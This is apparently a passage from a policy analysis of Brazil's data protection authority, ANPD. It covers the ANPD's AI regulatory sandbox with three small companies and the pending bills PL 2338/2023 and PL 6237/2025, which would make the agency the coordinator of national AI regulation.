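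The main safeguard under examination is pseudonymisation. For the tests, CIAAM set aside a dedicated computer that only the sandbox team can use, and agreed fixed times for Synapse to send data through an encrypted connection. These precautions protect passengers during the experiment but reveal little about how well Trajetto would protect them in everyday use. The first report asked for more evidence about Trajetto's data flows, security and handling of risks.

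Synapse scored 45 points in the second cycle, below the 50 needed to continue, but the ANPD let it stay under certain conditions. That was probably the right decision, because removing Synapse would have ended the chance to see whether the agency's advice could improve a weak product. Still, a minimum score means little if the ANPD waives it the first time a company falls short. The agency should explain when it would remove a company.

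### Metatext: security for AI agents

Metatext's Guardion.AI is a security platform for generative AI and for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Metatext had the highest score in the selection but needed the most adjustment afterwards. The team had to reduce the scope of its tests before the first cycle to take part.

The tests now focus on the tool's transparency and on data about bank customers. Banks are supposed to anonymise this data before Metatext receives it, and CIAAM has to check that it stays anonymous during processing. This is difficult with unstructured data such as free text, because a message with no name or account number may still identify someone by mentioning their job, town and recent purchase. Metatext is preparing synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) so that the team can test the tool without exposing customers.

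At the end of the first cycle, CIAAM was still working out how to test Guardion.AI. The narrower scope is more manageable, but the ANPD will probably learn less about AI agents from it.

### Lessons about the process

The first report came out on 2 July 2026, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*. It is more informative about the sandbox than about the companies because the first cycle involved no full tests, and the ANPD warned that its comments on the companies were not final conclusions.

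Each company had about three guidance meetings, on subjects such as the forms, secure connections and test data. CIAAM's legal team attended the technical meetings because technical problems often raised legal questions. Connecting STAIDOC to HarpIA took three rounds of adjustments. The report also found that companies were emailing documents to the CIAAM coordinator's university address when they should have kept them on a shared platform. It recommended a guide to preparing synthetic data, which future participants could also use.

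The programme was due to end in December 2026, but that schedule looks unrealistic. The first two cycles took about four and a half months. To finish on time, the ANPD would have to complete the other four in five months, nearly twice as fast. Neither third-cycle results nor a final report appears to have come out by early December. The team is supposed to deliver its combined recommendations for regulation only after the sixth cycle, so a delay would hold those up too.

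### What three small companies can show

The ANPD argues for starting small on the grounds that a limited trial lets a regulator and companies learn together, with safeguards, while it is still uncertain how the law applies to a new technology. Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes para IA* (2026) makes a similar argument for sandboxes generally, contrasting them with the usual linear process of writing rules around a single consultation. The Datasphere Initiative promotes sandboxes, but its argument fits the ANPD well, because examining three products closely has already required help from a university centre and the agency could not do the same for dozens.

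Some lessons from the sandbox should apply to larger companies. The ANPD planned 20 inspections of AI systems for 2026 and 2027, including recommendation engines and facial recognition, and its inspectors could reuse the sandbox's forms and tests. Prevvine's 29-point drop is only one case, and some of it may reflect differences in judgement between graders, but it is still a good reason to have outsiders check any company's self-assessment.

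Testing the sandbox's three products is unlikely to settle the hardest questions in the Meta case, such as whether legitimate interest can justify training on millions of people's posts. The participants are also volunteers who want the ANPD's help, and Metatext shared code with it. A large developer under investigation has more reason to withhold information and more money to fight an order.

Small companies that build on large developers' models could still reveal something about those developers, because the small companies can explain their products only as well as the information from their suppliers allows. If the tests showed which information was missing, the ANPD would have concrete evidence of what to require large developers to disclose.

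## The proposed role as coordinator of national AI regulation

At present the ANPD can demand information from AI developers only through data protection law and its newer duties over platforms. Two bills would put it at the centre of the SIA, a national system for regulating AI. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

PL 2338/2023, the general AI bill, sets out duties for companies and rights for people affected by their systems. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. PL 6237/2025, which the president sent to Congress in December 2025, deals mainly with the institutions that would apply such rules. The Chamber does not appear to have voted on either bill in November or early December 2026. It did finish voting on a digital markets competition bill, according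 to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, but that bill concerns the powers of Cade, the competition authority.

### How the ANPD came to be named

An earlier bill, PL 21/2020, which the Chamber of Deputies passed in 2021, would have left AI largely to Brazil's existing regulators, with no central authority.

The ANPD began arguing for a different model in 2023. In April 2024 Senator Eduardo Gomes, who was drafting the Senate's version of PL 2338/2023, proposed a hybrid. Regulators such as the Central Bank and the telecoms agency Anatel would keep authority over their sectors, and the executive would later choose an authority to coordinate them. The following month, the ANPD (2024) proposed itself as coordinator. It argued that it had the technical expertise and already protected a constitutional right that applies across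 the public and private sectors. It had little AI enforcement to cite, since the Meta order was still weeks away.

The ANPD also wanted the law to guarantee the coordinator's independence. Gomes's draft required technical, decision-making and financial autonomy. The ANPD proposed adding freedom from hierarchical subordination, and fixed terms and job security for directors, partly because the coordinator would have to regulate the government. These guarantees closely match those in the 2019 law on regulatory agencies, which did not yet cover the ANPD. It has since obtained them by becoming an agency, so this part of its request no longer depends on the AI bills.

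Several senators objected to the coordinator's role as residual regulator, with full powers over AI wherever no sector regulator exists. Two of them argued that the draft granted these powers twice and concentrated too much authority in one body. In *Complementação de Voto*, Gomes replied that the provisions filled a gap and did not overlap, and he kept the role. He conceded another point and removed the systems used by internet applications from the list of high-risk AI, because he now considered that entry too vague. A social network's recommendation engine would therefore not automatically count as high-risk.

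When the Senate passed the bill, it treated seven other AI bills as moot, including PL 21/2020. The Chamber is therefore reviewing a text that replaced its own approach with a more centralised one.

The Senate text of PL 2338/2023 names the ANPD as coordinator, but that provision is open to constitutional challenge because a senator, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced the bill. Under the Constitution, only the president can propose laws that create federal executive bodies, and the Supreme Federal Court has often applied the same rule to laws that give those bodies new duties. The president's signature would not fix a violation of this rule, so a company fined by the ANPD could ask a court to rule that the agency had no authority over it.

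The government's bill is meant to avoid this problem, as Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br, 2026) explained. The committee brings together government, business, academics and civil society.

### What PL 6237/2025 would set up

Marques Junior (2025), a director of the Brazilian Lawyers' Institute (IAB), proposed that the institute study the bill because the bill altered the arrangements in PL 2338/2023. The proposal reproduces the bill and the memorandum from the ministers behind it.

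The largest alteration is the Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence, which Article 1 creates. Its members would be the head of the ANPD and the heads of up to five unspecified ministries. Under Article 2, the council would set national AI policy and approve strategic guidelines for the ANPD and sector regulators to implement. It could also require them to consider updating the list of high-risk uses. The council would have to consult the rest of the SIA before approving guidelines, but could disregard the advice. Companies, civil society and people affected by AI would have seats on one advisory committee, and scientists and other experts would have seats on another.

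Article 5 would let the ANPD write binding general rules for the whole system. The bill mentions three subjects: what companies must disclose about their AI, how they assess an algorithm's impact, and how they report serious incidents. The list is open-ended, so the ANPD could regulate other subjects. The ANPD would also publish a single list of high-risk uses, showing which regulator is responsible for each, and accredit institutions to examine data for audits and research.

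The same article gives the ANPD much weaker powers over the state's own use of AI. The agency could ask public bodies what data they used to train a high-risk system, but could follow up only with recommendations and technical notes. In 2024 it had cited regulating the government as a reason it needed strong independence.

Article 6 would make the ANPD the residual regulator, with full power to write rules, inspect and punish in any economic or social activity that has no regulator of its own. This power would cover everything from the development of a model to its use.

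Article 7 sets out how regulators would classify more uses of AI as high-risk. Only a sector regulator, the ANPD or the council could start the process, although others could ask them to. The responsible regulator would weigh the likelihood and severity of harm, including harm to fundamental rights, vulnerable groups, health, children and cybersecurity. It would then analyse the impact of the proposed rule, hear from the companies and people affected, consult the SIA and provide a transition period.

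Gomes had defended an open list of risky uses in the Senate because a fixed one would give an unfair advantage to companies whose uses were not on it. Article 7 keeps the list open, but every addition would require a long procedure. The procedure is a reasonable protection for companies, though it is slow for a technology that changes within months, and the ANPD already struggles to finish the rules on its agenda.

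Under both bills, the ANPD would write general rules and act as residual regulator. In the Senate text, it would also coordinate the system, while the government's bill puts the council above it. Gomes's committee text included risks to the integrity of information and the democratic process in its criteria for high-risk uses. Article 7 does not mention these risks, although its reference to fundamental rights might cover some of them.

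PL 6237/2025 could not work properly on its own. It refers to obligations "in this Law" but contains hardly any duties for AI companies, and it lets regulators impose penalties but lists none. PL 2338/2023 contains both the duties and the penalties. Congress would therefore have to pass the two bills together or merge them, and if it merged them, it would have to take care not to bring back the constitutional defect.

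### A bank's credit model and a chatbot

The table shows how the work would be divided for a bank's credit-scoring model and for a general-purpose chatbot whose developer has no sector regulator. It assumes that both bills pass with the government's design and that the government's decree lists the Central Bank as a sector regulator, as it almost certainly would.

| | Bank's credit-scoring model | General-purpose chatbot |
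|---|---|---|
| General rules | ANPD, taking account of the council's guidelines | ANPD, taking account of the council's guidelines |
| Specific rules | Central Bank | ANPD |
| Inspection | Central Bank, or jointly with the ANPD | ANPD |
| Penalties under the AI law | Central Bank | ANPD |
| What the ANPD keeps under the LGPD | Legal basis, security, reviews of automated decisions, audits for discrimination | Legal basis for training data and users' conversations, protection of children's data |

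If a bank's model rejected an unusually high share of applicants from poor districts, the Central Bank would use an assessment in the ANPD's prescribed format to examine whether the bank had assessed and reduced that risk. The ANPD could also enforce the rejected applicants' rights under Article 20 of the LGPD.

A bank could face two proceedings over the same AI model. Article 55-K of the LGPD gives the ANPD sole power to impose the law's penalties, and its powers take priority over those of other bodies in matters of personal data. PL 6237/2025 allows joint investigations and lets the ANPD sign coordination agreements with sector regulators. The bill does not specify which regulator should act first or how to avoid punishing a company twice for the same conduct.

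The chatbot's developer would deal mainly with the ANPD. If the chatbot gave dangerous advice to an adult, the LGPD would be of little help unless the problem involved personal data. As residual regulator, the ANPD could address the advice itself.

The division of responsibility is less clear when the bank uses the same chatbot to serve its customers. The Central Bank would regulate the bank's use, and the ANPD would presumably remain responsible for the developer. But Article 8 also gives sector regulators power over AI development within their own fields, so both regulators might demand documents from the developer.

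### The council and the ANPD's independence

A council dominated by ministers is hard to reconcile with an agency that is supposed to be free of ministerial control. Five ministries would have seats on the council, leaving the ANPD with one seat in six. The council could influence the rules on which a fine was based, though it could not overturn the fine itself.

Defenders of the design can reply that an elected government should set national priorities and that the ANPD would still write the rules and decide cases. CGI.br welcomed both bills' arrangements as diverse and collaborative, and did not object to the council. It was asking for a seat on one of the advisory committees, so it had an interest in getting the system started.

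The council's control would depend on how far its guidelines bind the regulators, and the bill is inconsistent about that. Article 2 describes guidelines for the ANPD to implement, while Article 8 only requires regulators to take them into account. Article 9 carries the greatest risk because it would let regulators relax or waive companies' obligations but require them to observe the council's guidelines when doing so. Ministers who wanted to attract AI investment could use the guidelines to press for broad exemptions without intervening in any individual case.

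Congress could reduce this risk while keeping the council by stating that the council's guidelines cannot determine the content of technical rules or limit protections for people's rights. Machado da Costa reported in September that technology companies had fears about the Justice Ministry, which suggests that part of the industry would also prefer a regulator with some independence from ministers.

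### AI harms without personal data

The ANPD based its 2024 case on the close connection between AI and data protection. That connection is strong when a system scores borrowers or recognises faces, but much weaker when a model helps someone attack a computer network or when software controlling a factory fails.

The hybrid model partly addresses this objection, because existing regulators would handle many harms that have little to do with data. For example, the health regulator already knows how to assess medical devices. The ANPD's work has broadened to include child safety and intimate deepfakes, and it is hiring technical staff for its AI centre. Creating another agency would take years, as the ANPD's slow growth shows.

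Still, the bill would give the ANPD the most responsibility where data protection expertise is least sufficient. The agency would share work on credit scoring, which it understands well, with the Central Bank, but it would probably have to judge cybersecurity and other dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models largely alone. The 2024 order against Meta showed that the ANPD could stop a large developer quickly, but that dispute was about personal data.

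The objection is a good argument for staffing the ANPD with engineers and security specialists before it takes on the residual role, but a weaker one for choosing another body, because no existing sector regulator's remit covers general-purpose AI either.

### Whether sector regulators would accept a coordinator

Sector regulators would lose little formal authority. They would write the specific rules for their industries, inspect companies and impose penalties. According to the ministers' memorandum, the bill creates no new sector regulators and gives the existing ones the power to regulate AI in their own fields. The ANPD would have to consult them before issuing general rules and publish its analysis of their comments.

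Sector regulators are more likely to resist over where their powers end and the ANPD's begin. Rivalry over digital regulation dates back to at least 2023, when Anatel offered to supervise digital platforms while Congress was debating an earlier bill. The current bill is unclear about who would settle disputes over whether an activity already has a regulator. The council could issue guidelines on coordinating sector regulators' powers, and the government would decide by decree which bodies counted as sector regulators. Ministers would therefore have considerable influence over how much was left for the ANPD to regulate.

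The Central Bank is a special case because a complementary law of 2021 protects it from subordination to any ministry. Such a law ranks above ordinary legislation within its own subject, so the Central Bank would have a strong legal argument for refusing if the council or the ANPD tried to impose detailed rules on banks' AI. The ANPD will probably achieve more by using its power to sign agreements than by insisting on its general rules.

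Business groups wanted a more direct role. One Senate amendment would have added three representatives of employers' confederations to the SIA, but Gomes rejected it because the system was meant to coordinate public bodies.

### The missed vote and the rules made meanwhile

The Chamber did not hold the vote planned for May 2026. On 9 June its president, Hugo Motta, said the text was still being drafted and had to be discussed with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the Senate. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*). By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA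 habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 hearings by the Chamber's special committee between May and September 2025, so a lack of debate was not the problem. But the bill covers much more than the ANPD. It would also make AI developers pay copyright holders (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026). By October 2026, the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

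The rapporteur's intentions are also in dispute. In *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (Prado, 2026), the director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil accused Ribeiro of working to hollow out AI regulation. The accusation comes from an opponent, and the text that Ribeiro puts to a vote will be better evidence of his intentions.

Other authorities have issued rules on AI without waiting for Congress. The National Council of Justice adopted rules on AI in the courts in March 2025, and the Federal Council of Medicine regulated doctors' use of AI in February 2026. The Superior Electoral Court requires campaigns to label AI-generated content and bans deepfakes. The National Council of Justice and the Superior Electoral Court belong to the judiciary, so a government decree probably could not place them under the ANPD's coordination.
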